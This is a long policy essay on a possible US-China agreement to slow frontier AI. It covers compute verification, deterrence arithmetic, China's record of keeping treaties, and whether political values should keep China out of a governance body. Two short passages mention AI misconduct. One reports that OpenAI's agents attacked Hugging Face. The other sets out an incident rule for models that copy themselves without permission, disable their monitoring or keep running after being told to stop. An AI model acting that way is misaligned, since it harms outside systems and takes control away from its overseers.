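Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) why states keep paying for arms races that an agreement could end. An agreement needs enough monitoring to show that each side is complying, but the same monitoring can reveal where a state's forces are, how they work and where they are weak. If any monitoring thorough enough to catch cheating would also reveal too much to be safe, the states reach no agreement, even if both would rather disarm. Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in the great-power competition before the Second World War, in the Cold War, and in the dispute over Iraq's weapons after 1991. Those arms races account for almost 40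 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries.

Countries can sometimes verify an agreement without revealing much sensitive information. The United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missile silos by satellite without learning how the missiles inside worked, which made the first limits on missile numbers possible in 1972. Counting AI chips in a warehouse is somewhat similar, but reading the code that trains a model would reveal much more about how the technology works.

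Some proposals for catching cheating could also help a rival. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* recommends "Whole-Lab Inspection", under which American and Chinese inspectors would have broad physical access to frontier companies and could read their internal communications and work logs. This is low-tech and would probably catch most serious cheating, but it would also let Chinese inspectors read the correspondence of Anthropic's best engineers. That would be a major change for the company, which in September 2025 barred majority Chinese-owned firms anywhere in the world from using its models.

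China would probably learn more than the United States from equal access. Its developers are behind, and several already publish their model weights, so American inspectors would find fewer secrets. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes China's strategy as "fast follow", which includes catching up in chip production and using AI well in industry. Leaked knowledge is especially useful to a country with that strategy.

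Some of this knowledge will leak anyway, through distillation and spying. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think that espionage could make any advantage short-lived. If they are right, inspectors would add little to what spies already find out. But copying a model's answers doesn't reveal everything about how its makers trained it, and an inspector in the building might see the rest. Rules that limit what members learn could reduce the danger, but would also limit what they can verify.

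### Who gets caught

The Biological Weapons Convention is a bad precedent for trusting a closed society to keep an unverified treaty. The United States ended its biological weapons programme in 1969, and the convention, which has no inspectors, opened for signature in 1972. The Soviet Union signed it and then built a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people, much of it under a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Western governments learned its scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

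An American AI company would struggle to keep such a secret for long. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the outside evaluator METR published an investigation within weeks, and Amodei used the case to argue for slowing down. American companies also face private lawsuits, congressional hearings and employees who talk to reporters. In China, Liu Shengyu cut short a remark about communism in his blog post because he feared the censors would block it. A DeepSeek employee who knew about an illegal training run would have far more to fear from disclosing it.

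Liu's post did go viral, though, so Chinese laboratories aren't completely opaque. American openness has limits too, since courts and reporters can see much less of a classified military programme than of a commercial one. If armies and intelligence agencies end up with the most dangerous models, the two countries will differ less in openness than people who raise this objection assume.

The damage from unequal compliance also depends on what the rules demand. If an agreement requires companies to test whether their models can help people make biological weapons, and American companies already do so, they lose almost nothing when a Chinese company cheats. If it requires companies to stop training larger models, American companies that comply could lose their lead to a Chinese company that cheats.

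### Talking as a way to slow the leader

Fortune (2026) describes a long-held belief that pausing AI would give China an advantage. President Trump wrote in September, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues), and Leavy (2026) agreed in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. OpenAI had warned the US government in March 2025 of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Abiri quotes that warning as one of many examples of people using the race with China to argue against regulation.

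Another worry is that a rival could exploit the negotiations themselves, as the Soviet Union did during the Cold War. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they negotiated a ban. In September 1961 the Soviet Union suddenly resumed with a large series of tests that it had clearly been preparing, and the Americans were less ready. Yet two years later the three countries signed a treaty banning all but underground tests, so the talks had some value even though one side had exploited them.

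An American pause during AI talks would be similarly risky. The draft agreement on superintelligence described below estimates that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into a unilateral American pause. Catching up might take longer if the pause also slowed the Chinese developers who learn from American models, as the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* predicts, but the evidence on how much they rely on those models is mixed.

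However, the United States can negotiate without pausing AI development. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to develop the ability to pace automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress recommends using the existing dialogue with China to write guidelines and prepare verification measures, so that both are ready if the two governments later want a deal. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) made a similar case before the September talks and called for a common definition of urgent safety concerns. None of these proposals requires an American company to stop training models. The greater danger is probably that Washington would delay new chip controls to keep the talks pleasant, though it could also delay them for other reasons.

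### What verification would involve

Computing power is easier to count than intelligence. Training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive chips, and only a few companies can make the best ones. An inspectorate could therefore start with the hardware and examine the software only where it had to. The main methods differ in how much they reveal:

| Method | What it can show | What it may give away |
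|---|---|---|
| Registry of advanced chips | How many each country has, and where | Locations that an enemy could attack |
| Monitoring of chip factories | Whether all new chips enter the registry | Output and production problems |
| Monitoring of power use | Whether a large undeclared data centre exists | Little beyond its size and location |
| Inspection of data centres | Whether chips are training a new model or running an old one | Hardware and perhaps software designs |
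| Confidential disclosures by companies and staff | Planned training runs, accidents and suspected breaches | Anything the body's staff fail to keep secret |
| Inspection of whole laboratories | Whether researchers are doing banned work | Training methods |

The registry would be difficult to start. Feith told senators that smuggling and loopholes may have brought vast quantities of advanced American technology to China. Chips obtained this way are the least likely to be recorded, and a Chinese company that declared them would be admitting that it had evaded US export controls. Some kind of amnesty might be necessary, and it would be hard to get through Congress. However, the Chip Security bill that Amodei supports would require exported chips to have a way of verifying their location, and the same technology could later help a registry.

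China's own chips are a growing part of the problem. An analysis in Anthropic's paper, cited by The Decoder, put Huawei's total computing capacity at four per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and two per cent in 2027. While that share stays small, American and allied export records will cover most of the world's advanced chips. If Chinese chip production grows faster than Anthropic expects, inspectors will also need access to the factories.

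### A draft agreement with the United States and China at its centre

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that has warned for decades that AI could cause human extinction, drafted a complete agreement. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would put the United States and China in charge as the first members of an Executive Council, which could later admit other powerful states. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and the checks on compliance, but each of the two countries could also verify compliance with its own intelligence services. Other states could join the agreement at any time.

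The draft would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ operations, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations as the upper limit. No one could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. The members would restrict research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect, and check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. Enforcement would start with sanctions and visa bans and extend to disrupting a dangerous project if necessary.

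The agreement would develop in stages. At first, intelligence agencies and police would track down existing chips, and inspectors would have continuous physical access to them. As engineers developed tamper-resistant on-chip controls, inspectors could visit less often and owners could use more of the hardware for safe purposes. Membership would also widen because, by the draft's estimate, an agreement between only the United States and China would fail within a couple of years, when developers elsewhere caught up.

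The upper limit of 10²⁴ operations would be hard to enforce. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 chips would take about two years to reach it, but roughly 130 could do so in three months. Those 130 chips would cost around $4 million at the 2025 prices in the draft, and a company could hide them in an ordinary office building. A run a hundred times larger would need nearly 13,000 chips for three months, costing about $400 million and using as much electricity as a small town. Inspectors would be much more likely to find that run. The limit is low partly because better methods let developers get more out of the same computing power each year, which would make small secret runs increasingly dangerous.

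Scher and colleagues admit that their proposed agreement would give up the American lead, might leak sensitive information through inspections, and would create some new opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a ten per cent chance of extinction intolerable. A reader who thinks the risk is much lower, or that careful companies can manage it, has little reason to accept the same terms. Scher and colleagues also say that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

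### When cheating doesn't pay

Verification can deter cheating without catching every breach, as long as a member that cheats can expect to lose more than it gains. Let *p* be the probability that inspectors catch a member cheating, G what the member gains if it escapes notice, and L what it loses if caught. The expected loss exceeds the expected gain when *p*L is greater than (1 − *p*)G, which means that *p* must be greater than G/(G + L). If G is 4 and L is 6, the chance of detection must exceed 40 per cent.

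The formula can also express the worry about open and closed societies. Suppose courts, reporters and employees give the United States a 70 per cent chance of being caught cheating, while China's chance is only 30 per cent. With the same G and L, the United States would lose 3 on average by cheating and China would gain 1. The agreement would then bind only the honest side, as the critics fear. To change that, inspectors would have to raise China's chance of being caught by just over ten percentage points, a much smaller task than making China as open as the United States.

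The longer a secret project runs, the more likely inspectors are to find it. If they have a five per cent chance of discovering it in any given month, they have a 14 per cent chance over three months and just over 40 per cent over ten. A slow project that needs a large data centre is therefore much easier to deter than a quick one on a few hundred chips.

If secretly building a superintelligence would bring lasting dominance, G might be 24 instead of 4, which would raise the threshold to 80 per cent. People who expect AI to give a decisive advantage should therefore demand the strictest verification, and they may reasonably conclude that no achievable level is enough.

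Governments also have to act on the breaches that inspectors find. Fred Iklé, an American strategist, made this point about nuclear treaties in *After Detection—What?* (1961). If inspectors find 60 per cent of breaches and the other government punishes only 60 per cent of those, the chance that a breach is punished is 36 per cent. With the original G and L, that is below the 40 per cent threshold, so cheating pays again. Export controls are a weaker penalty if they stay in place however China behaves. To deter cheating, the United States might have to relax some controls first so that it has something to take away. If L fell to 2 because there was little left to withdraw, the threshold would rise to 67 per cent.

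### Does China keep its agreements?

China's record of following international rules is mixed. It revised more than two thousand national laws and regulations when it joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2001, and it cut its average tariff from 15.3 to 9.8 per cent by 2010. It has usually changed specific measures after losing a WTO case. In 2014, for example, WTO judges ruled against its export quotas on rare earths (metals used in electronics and magnets), and China abolished the quotas at the start of 2015.

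Other rulings had much less effect. In 2012 the WTO found that China was unfairly shutting out foreign payment-card companies. China changed its rules, but no American company could process domestic payments there until 2020, when Chinese companies already dominated the market. In a 2014 article, the legal scholar Timothy Webster called this kind of response "paper compliance". In 2016 Mark Wu of Harvard argued in *The "China, Inc." Challenge to Global Trade Governance* that WTO rules were not written for an economy in which the Party, the state and nominally private firms are so closely connected. By January 2018 the US Trade Representative had concluded that supporting China's entry on those terms was a mistake.

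Simon Lester, Huan Zhu and James Bacchus, a former WTO judge, disagreed in *Disciplining China's Trade Practices at the WTO* (2018). They found that China had complied reasonably well with the rulings against it, and thought other countries should bring more cases. The two sides are partly talking about different promises. China has kept many narrow commitments that a panel could check, but has done worse on the broad expectation that it would let markets guide its economy. A limit on computing power looks more like a narrow commitment, such as a tariff limit. China would probably do worse on a promise of "responsible AI development", as it did on market reform.

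In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets online to help its own companies. The security company FireEye reported in June 2016 that break-ins by suspected Chinese groups had fallen from around 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten. The fall began in mid-2014, over a year before the agreement, so the agreement cannot have started it. American prosecutors had indicted five Chinese officers in May 2014, and Xi was reorganising the army and fighting corruption in it, which may have stopped soldiers from hacking for private profit. In November 2018 a senior official at the US National Security Agency said that China was well outside the terms of the deal. By then the two countries were in a trade war, so Beijing had less to lose by breaking it.

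The agreement had no inspectors and no agreed penalties, so the low point in 2016 is perhaps more surprising than the later breaches. Together they suggest that pressure can change Chinese behaviour, at least for a while, and that it reverts when the pressure stops working.

China once denounced most arms control treaties but later joined them. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and has received hundreds of inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But during the 1990s, Chinese companies sold missile parts and nuclear equipment to Pakistan, sometimes after Beijing had promised restraint. American compliance reports still raise doubts about past biological weapons work and about activity at China's nuclear test site.

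Scholars disagree about why China's behaviour improved. Evan Medeiros, in *Reluctant Restraint* (2007), gives much of the credit to American pressure and incentives. Alastair Iain Johnston, in *Social States* (2008), argues that Chinese diplomats and experts also absorbed the norms of the institutions they worked in. His strongest example is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which China signed in 1996. China had carried out 45 tests by then and the United States more than a thousand, so stopping left China behind in warhead design. This is some evidence against Salib's view that China would never accept second place. However, China could still build more warheads of the types it had, and it has been doing so rapidly since about 2020. Neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty.

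China has been less willing to limit the number of its warheads. It refuses to join American and Russian arms talks because its arsenal is much smaller than theirs, and in July 2024 it suspended nuclear talks with Washington over arms sales to Taiwan. An AI agreement could face both problems, since China is behind in computing power and Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips. Critics also cite China's rejection of a tribunal's ruling on the South China Sea in 2016, and Britain accuses it of breaking its treaty commitments on Hong Kong. In both cases Beijing considered its sovereignty at stake, as it might if foreign inspectors asked to enter a military data centre.

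The United States has its own credibility problem. It left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, when international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. It has left the Paris climate agreement twice. At the WTO, administrations of both parties have blocked the appointment of appeal judges. As a result, since December 2019 a country that loses a case can appeal to a court that no longer functions, as the United States has done.

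A Chinese official deciding whether to slow down DeepSeek would mostly care whether American companies would still be under the same limits after the next election. Leaving a treaty lawfully is better than cheating on it, because the other side at least knows. But when the United States left the missile treaty, it gave the required six months' notice, and Chinese developers currently need about that long to catch up with an American model.

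## Are China's political values a reason to keep it out?

Some people would oppose including China in a governance body even if inspectors could catch every breach. Many of them worry that democracies might have to weaken the rules, or make them less liberal, to get Beijing to sign. Others think a seat would lend respectability to a repressive government and make the other members complicit in what it does. Good drafting could ease the first concern but would do little to address the second.

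Basu (2026), who studies digital sovereignty at Leiden University, gives a strong version of the worry about rules in *China's Pivot on Global AI*. Basu argues that China sees AI governance as a way to entrench state control, and that America's retreat from international forums has given Beijing an opening to "hollow out liberal norms" in developing countries. Whether a shared body would help Beijing do this depends largely on what China asks for, most of which is public.

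### What China's government asks for

China set out its basic position in the *Global AI Governance Initiative*, which its Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in October 2023. China wants AI suppliers to obey the laws of the countries they sell to, and it opposes using AI to interfere in another state's "social systems and social order". It says that all countries should have equal rights to develop AI, whatever their political system, and that nobody should form exclusive groups to hold others back. It also wants AI to always remain under human control, and it supports an international institution for AI within the United Nations framework.

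Some of this is a complaint about American export controls. But several clauses would look normal in a Western text, such as those on risk-based testing, privacy, and avoiding discrimination by ethnicity or belief. China even lists democracy and freedom among humanity's common values.

The thirteen points of the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, are mostly about development, including data centres, energy, training and help for poorer countries. Point 10, on safety, calls on governments to assess risks, build a system for testing AI, share information about threats and prepare emergency responses. Point 11 makes the UN the "main channel" for digital governance and calls for respect for sovereignty. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026), a further plan from July 2026 keeps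 the emphasis on development, and its eight areas include data, computing power and open source.

*China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is mainly about digital sovereignty. China wants governments to lead, and opposes replacing them with "private sector governance". The paper claims the right to choose AI products and a technology path, but does not explicitly claim a right to control information. However, the ministry presents digital sovereignty as the next step after cyber sovereignty, the principle that each country may regulate the internet as it likes. Xi Jinping defended that principle in 2015, and China uses it to justify blocking foreign websites.

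At home, China's central government is much more explicit about content. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require companies to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and keep their models from producing anything that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. The Party's official list of these values includes democracy, freedom and equality, so governments that use the same words may not hold the same values.

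A 2024 standard from China's cybersecurity standards committee set numerical thresholds for the requirement. Each company needs a bank of at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of those the testers try. The company also needs a bank of at least 500 questions on subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, and the model may refuse no more than 5 per cent of these questions. A developer therefore can't just block everything political and has to make the model give acceptable answers.

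These measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China, so Beijing is not asking other countries to make their models uphold socialist values. But Chinese models can easily be used abroad, and Basu warns that one might censor content about the right to protest wherever it runs. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) shares the concern. Open weights make this less of a problem, at least for users with some technical skill. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer the questions DeepSeek's own version avoided.

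### How the texts compare

The obvious Western counterparts are the principles in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) and the Council of Europe (2024) convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The OECD has 38 members, mostly rich democracies, and its principles are not binding. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, meant its convention to bind governments, but the convention needs five ratifications to take effect. By September 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States and Japan, and the EU had become its first party in May, according to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026).

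The texts differ most on **surveillance**. In the convention's preamble, the signatories oppose the use of AI for "repressive purposes", including arbitrary or unlawful surveillance and censorship. China's international texts contain nothing about state surveillance. China opposes the illegal collection of personal information, but that doesn't cover the large amount that Chinese law allows the police to collect.

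The convention is weaker than its preamble suggests. Under Article 3, governments don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, provided they respect international human rights law, and it doesn't cover national defence. China describes its surveillance in Xinjiang as counter-terrorism. If China joined the convention, it would surely invoke the national security exemption, and the dispute would then be about whether the surveillance respects international human rights law.

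Only the Western texts explicitly protect freedom of **expression**. The OECD asks those who develop and use AI to respect it even when dealing with disinformation. Parties to the convention must seek to protect people's ability to "freely form opinions". In its 2023 initiative, China opposes disinformation and the manipulation of public opinion but includes no matching protection for speech, so a government could censor speech without contradicting the text.

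The Chinese texts make stronger demands for **non-interference** than the OECD principles or the convention. The OECD principles have no clause on it. The convention lets each government apply the common principles in a way that suits its own legal system, but it also lets members restrict the participation of a state that the Council of Europe has expelled for serious violations of the rule of law and human rights. China would be unlikely to accept a clause like that.

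The Chinese and OECD texts are closest on human control. China wants AI always to remain under human control, and the OECD wants people to be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. Laboratories in Hangzhou and San Francisco need much the same means of shutting a system down, even if a Party body would give the order in Hangzhou.

China has also endorsed language more liberal than its own. At the Osaka summit in June 2019, the G20 leaders, including Xi, welcomed principles drawn from the OECD's, under which AI developers should respect human rights and democratic values. Chinese censorship and surveillance continued as before. Critics who expect common rules to be ineffective can cite this, although a non-binding annex to a summit declaration rarely changes any government's behaviour.

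### Fifteen agreements on one scale

A study from Beijing tries to measure these differences. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, coded fifteen international agreements, bodies and laws on AI, giving each 0, 0.5 or 1 for its emphasis on various principles. They then combined five of the scores into an index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

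The index can run from −2, for a text concerned only with rights and safety, to +3. These are the main results:

| Agreement or body | Who can join | Orientation |
|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | Any state | +2.0 |
| BRICS statement on AI | Members of the BRICS group | +2.0 |
| China's 2023 initiative | Any state | +1.5 |
| African Union strategy | African states | +1.5 |
| UNESCO recommendation | Any state | +1.0 |
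| UN panel and dialogue | Any state | 0.0 |
| OECD principles | States that meet a capability test | −1.0 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | States with shared values | −1.0 |
| G7 Hiroshima process | States with shared values | −1.5 |
| Council of Europe convention | States with shared values | −1.5 |
| EU AI Act | EU states | −2.0 |

Guey and colleagues conclude that no existing multilateral body both admits any state, whatever its values, and focuses on sovereignty and development. Only WAICO and China's 2023 initiative do both. They also find that the bodies that screen members for shared values are the ones that lean towards rights and safety.

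The supposed gap depends on where Guey and colleagues draw a line. UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, is open to any state and scores +1.0, half a point below China's initiative. If another researcher gave UNESCO's recommendation half a point less for rights, the two would tie. Guey and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested whether independent coders would reach the same scores. They picked fifteen cases from more than a hundred. They also scored WAICO before it existed, using its founders' statements of intent, while several of the Western entries are negotiated legal texts. Four of the five researchers work at Tsinghua University, which is close to China's AI policy establishment, though the team has published its data so that others can check it.

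A bigger problem for the question of shared rules is that the index puts rights and safety on the same side. An agreement with full marks for sovereignty, development, openness and safety, but none for rights, would score +2. It would score the same if the marks for rights and safety were swapped. The index therefore can't show whether China rejects safety rules or accepts them and rejects rights, and China's official texts fit the second description much better.

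### Agreeing for different reasons

Governments may not need the same values to accept the same rule. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the American philosopher John Rawls considered this problem within a single country, asking how citizens with incompatible religions and philosophies could live under common institutions. He hoped for an *overlapping consensus*, in which each group supports the same basic principles for its own moral reasons. He contrasted this with a *modus vivendi*, a truce that each side keeps only while the balance of power makes it worthwhile. His example was a treaty between two states with opposed aims.

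An AI agreement between the United States and China would start out as a truce, or what Rawls called a modus vivendi. He thought such truces could grow into shared principles. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century put up with each other because neither could win, and their descendants came to believe in toleration. But that took generations, and nobody expects frontier AI development to pause for that long, so an agreement would have to work while it was still a truce.

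The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has a less demanding idea. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), he observed that people often agree on a particular result without agreeing on why it is right. Some want to protect an endangered species for its own sake, others because it keeps an ecosystem stable or might yield a medicine, and they can all vote for the same law. People can also agree on a general phrase while disagreeing about what it requires. This suggests that AI rules should refer to specific events. American and Chinese engineers are much more likely to mean the same thing by "the model copied itself to an outside server" than by "trustworthy AI".

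Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and four colleagues in Cambridge and Beijing applied similar thinking to AI in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020). They argued that misunderstanding and mistrust may be bigger obstacles than real conflicts of value. Western accounts of China's social credit system, for instance, often wrongly described it as a single score for every citizen. The researchers also argued that countries can cooperate on some issues while disagreeing on others, and they recommended translating more key documents and holding more exchanges between researchers. These steps would help, but they would not settle the disagreement about whether people may criticise the Party.

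Some Chinese commentators make a similar distinction between technical risks and values. In Henan Provincial Government's *China's cyber governance stance hailed* (2026), a commentator named Xin accepts that work on the values of AI systems "must address universal technical risks", but objects to "a singular ideological template". This distinction is a reasonable basis for a narrow agreement, though it also suits a government that would like to keep human rights off the agenda.

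### Reporting a loss of control

Suppose a governance body required its members to report within 72 hours any incident in which a model copied itself to a computer without permission, disabled its monitoring, or continued after its operators told it to stop. An American official might support this rule to protect the public. A Chinese official might support it because an uncontrolled AI would also be outside the Party's control. They could adopt the same text without discussing whose reason was better.

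Both sides have already accepted most of what they would need to share information about AI risks. China's Action Plan calls for sharing information about AI safety threats, and parties to the Council of Europe convention must exchange information about AI's significant effects on rights and democracy, including risks that arise in research. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern about loss of control in the second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework. An influential standards body released that version in September 2025, with contributions from leading laboratories, universities and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei. The framework is guidance, so it doesn't oblige companies to report anything, but it gives Chinese officials a domestic text to cite.

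Ideological opponents have agreed on this sort of rule before. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, governments took only five months to negotiate a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. It required them to report accidents whose fallout might cross a border. The United States, the Soviet Union and China all signed it on the day it opened for signature, without first settling their disagreements over communism.

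Political values could still get into an AI version through the definitions. A Chinese regulator might regard a chatbot that insults Xi Jinping as out of control, since its developer had trained it not to. To avoid this, the rule would need to cover what a system does to computers and not the opinions it expresses. Graylin also found in Shanghai that Chinese regulators and companies pay little attention to loss of control. That would make the rule harder to negotiate, but indifference is easier to overcome than a conflict of values, and a serious accident at a Chinese laboratory would probably end it.

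### Limits on facial recognition

A rule on facial recognition would be much harder. EU law forbids the police from using real-time facial recognition in public, with exceptions such as finding a missing person or a suspect in a serious crime. Even then, a court or an independent authority normally has to approve its use in advance.

China also restricts facial recognition, but mainly its private use. A law professor, Guo Bing, sued a Hangzhou wildlife park that required face scans from season-ticket holders, and in 2020 a court ordered the park to delete his data. Since June 2025, businesses may not make a face scan the only way to verify a customer if another method would work. Cameras in public places must serve public security, but the police have wide discretion over what public security requires, and no independent court oversees them.

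European and Chinese diplomats could easily agree that facial recognition in public must be "lawful and necessary for public safety". A police chief in Paris and another in Ürümqi, the capital of Xinjiang, could both comply without changing anything. A more specific rule might forbid the police to sort people by ethnicity and require them to get permission from a court that the government doesn't control. China couldn't follow that rule without changing its political system.

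One such hollow agreement already exists. In November 2021 all 193 member states of UNESCO, including China, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI, which says AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". This is clearer than anything in the OECD principles, but the recommendation has no inspectors or penalties, and there is little sign that it has led China to reduce surveillance in Xinjiang. Values-based critics are right about rules of this kind.

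The rule on incidents limits machines and the companies that run them, and the Chinese government is quite willing to limit companies, but a rule on police cameras would limit the government itself. The camera rule would also be harder to verify, because an inspector needs less cooperation from the state to count chips than to find out why the police followed someone.

Safety testing lies between the two. In its position paper, China calls for global standards for assessing the risks of large models, and the Action Plan suggests that countries recognise each other's safety assessments. Mutual recognition would save developers work, but Chinese tests cover political content as well as dangerous capabilities. If a European regulator accepted a Chinese certificate in full, it would be endorsing a test of whether a model refuses the political questions that China requires it to refuse. If the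 Chinese testers reported the results on biological weapons separately, the regulator could accept those and ignore the rest.

If a common agreement leaves out facial recognition, democracies can still keep stricter laws at home and a stricter treaty among themselves, as the Council of Europe convention allows. Omitting the subject is much safer than including a general clause on respect for digital sovereignty, which Chinese diplomats could quote whenever another member criticised censorship. If China insisted on such a clause, democracies would do better to settle for a narrower body, or none.

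### Sitting beside a repressive government

Some opponents of inclusion would reject even a well-written agreement because of how China's government has used technology against its own citizens. The best-documented case is Xinjiang, the north-western region where most of China's Uyghurs live. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of an app that police there used, and *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) describes how it worked. The app sent information to a central database, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which also collected data from checkpoints and cameras, some with facial recognition. The app directed officers to investigate 36 types of people, including those who used too much electricity or avoided their neighbours.

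In one week of June 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious, according to Chinese government documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in November 2019. The authorities interned 15,683 of them in camps, which the documents call education and training, and arrested another 706. In August 2022 the UN's human rights office concluded that China's detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims might amount to crimes against humanity. The Human Rights Council then voted not to debate the office's report. China rejects its findings and describes the camps as vocational centres that prevented terrorism.

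Much of the platform seems to have relied on fairly simple rules. A modern language model could also read the messages and listen to the calls, so what other members would be helping with is a serious question.

In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), the philosophers Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin argue that how much blame someone deserves for contributing to another's wrongdoing depends on how bad the wrong is, how much the contribution helps, how responsible the contributor is for making it, and whether the contributor shares the wrongdoer's purpose. The wrong in Xinjiang is very bad, but a member that receives a Chinese report about an escaped model contributes nothing to it. A member that trained Chinese police laboratories in video analysis would contribute a good deal, and a body that jointly developed AI and shared the finished model might contribute even more.

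Ordinary trade can aid repression more than diplomacy does. In 2025 an Associated Press investigation found that American companies had largely designed and built China's surveillance system. Governments can stop such sales and still meet Chinese officials. In October 2019 the United States restricted exports to Hikvision, SenseTime, Megvii and other Chinese companies over their role in Xinjiang, while continuing trade talks with Beijing.

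A seat could also help a government by giving it standing as a respectable participant, though this benefit is harder to measure. Chinese state media would certainly report a place on the board, and a Uyghur exile might reasonably feel betrayed. But China is already a permanent member of the UN Security Council, so an ordinary seat in a technical organisation would add little to its standing. Hosting the headquarters or holding the top post would add more.

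Rawls's *The Law of Peoples* (1999), the best-known attempt to decide which governments deserve standing, argues that liberal societies should accept some non-democratic ones as equals. These *decent* peoples are not aggressive, they respect a short list of basic human rights, and they consult their citizens, who may dissent and can expect an answer. Rawls deliberately left out competitive elections, so one-party rule alone would not disqualify China, but interning people for their religion and ethnicity would, because the list of rights includes personal liberty and enough freedom of conscience to practise a religion. Rawls called states that violate such rights *outlaw states* and thought other peoples may condemn them and, in grave cases, impose sanctions or even intervene.

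But Rawls was describing who belongs to a society of peoples "in good standing", not whom to negotiate with about a shared danger. He wanted well-ordered peoples to expose cruel regimes in public, either through institutions like the UN or through their own alliances. Members of a forum can expose a government that also belongs to it. Rawls's theory therefore gives democracies a good reason to deny China the honour of leading a body, but much less reason to refuse its accident reports.

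In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane judge the institution rather than its members. They ask whether it avoids serious injustices, whether it brings benefits that feasible alternatives would not, and whether its conduct matches its stated goals and procedures. An organisation that shares incident reports with China could meet these standards, particularly if one without China would miss half the incidents. Even an organisation made up entirely of democracies would fail them if it helped police identify Uyghurs.

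Buchanan and Keohane also doubt that the consent of governments can make an institution legitimate when many of those governments don't represent their people. They give weight to the continuing consent of democratic states. On this view, China's signature is useful because China controls laboratories, but it adds little moral authority. The consent of democracies adds more, so they should be ready to withdraw it if the body starts to serve repression.

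### Does the Party speak for 1.4 billion people?

The argument that a seat would give China's people a say depends on how well their government represents them. They vote directly only for the lowest levels of the people's congresses, and the authorities screen the candidates. The ruling Communist Party has about 100 million members, roughly seven per cent of the population.

The Party's defenders answer that it has popular support, and surveys seem to support this. Researchers at Harvard found in 2016 that more than nine in ten Chinese respondents were satisfied with the central government. But people may hesitate to criticise the Party in a survey. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Steven Schick tested this with a list experiment in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024). They asked people how many statements on a list they agreed with, but not which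 ones. A random half saw one extra statement, about the Party, so the difference between the two groups' averages showed what share agreed with it. Support for the Party fell from around 90 per cent under direct questioning to between 50 and 70 per cent. Even this range might be too high, since some respondents may not have trusted the method.

Support of 50 per cent would be high for many elected leaders, but support in a survey doesn't let anyone remove a government, and it leaves out the people who have most to fear. A Chinese delegate could represent a factory worker in Chengdu tolerably well on preventing an AI-assisted epidemic, where the worker and the Party want the same thing, but would represent a Uyghur in Kashgar very badly on facial recognition. The case for including China on behalf of its 1.4 billion people is therefore strongest for a body that deals with catastrophic risks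 and weakest for one that sets rules for the police. Other members also have a reason to hear from Chinese exiles and independent experts, whom Beijing will not appoint.

### Do democracies apply the test to everyone?

Chinese officials could fairly ask why this test comes up mainly for China. Egypt, whose government jails its critics, was a guest at the G7's Évian summit. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, both monarchies without competitive national elections, have joined Pax Silica, the US-led coalition on AI and its supply chain. Georgia signed the Council of Europe's AI convention on its opening day, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). Months earlier, Georgia's parliament had passed a law against "foreign influence" that the Council's own legal advisers had urged it to repeal.

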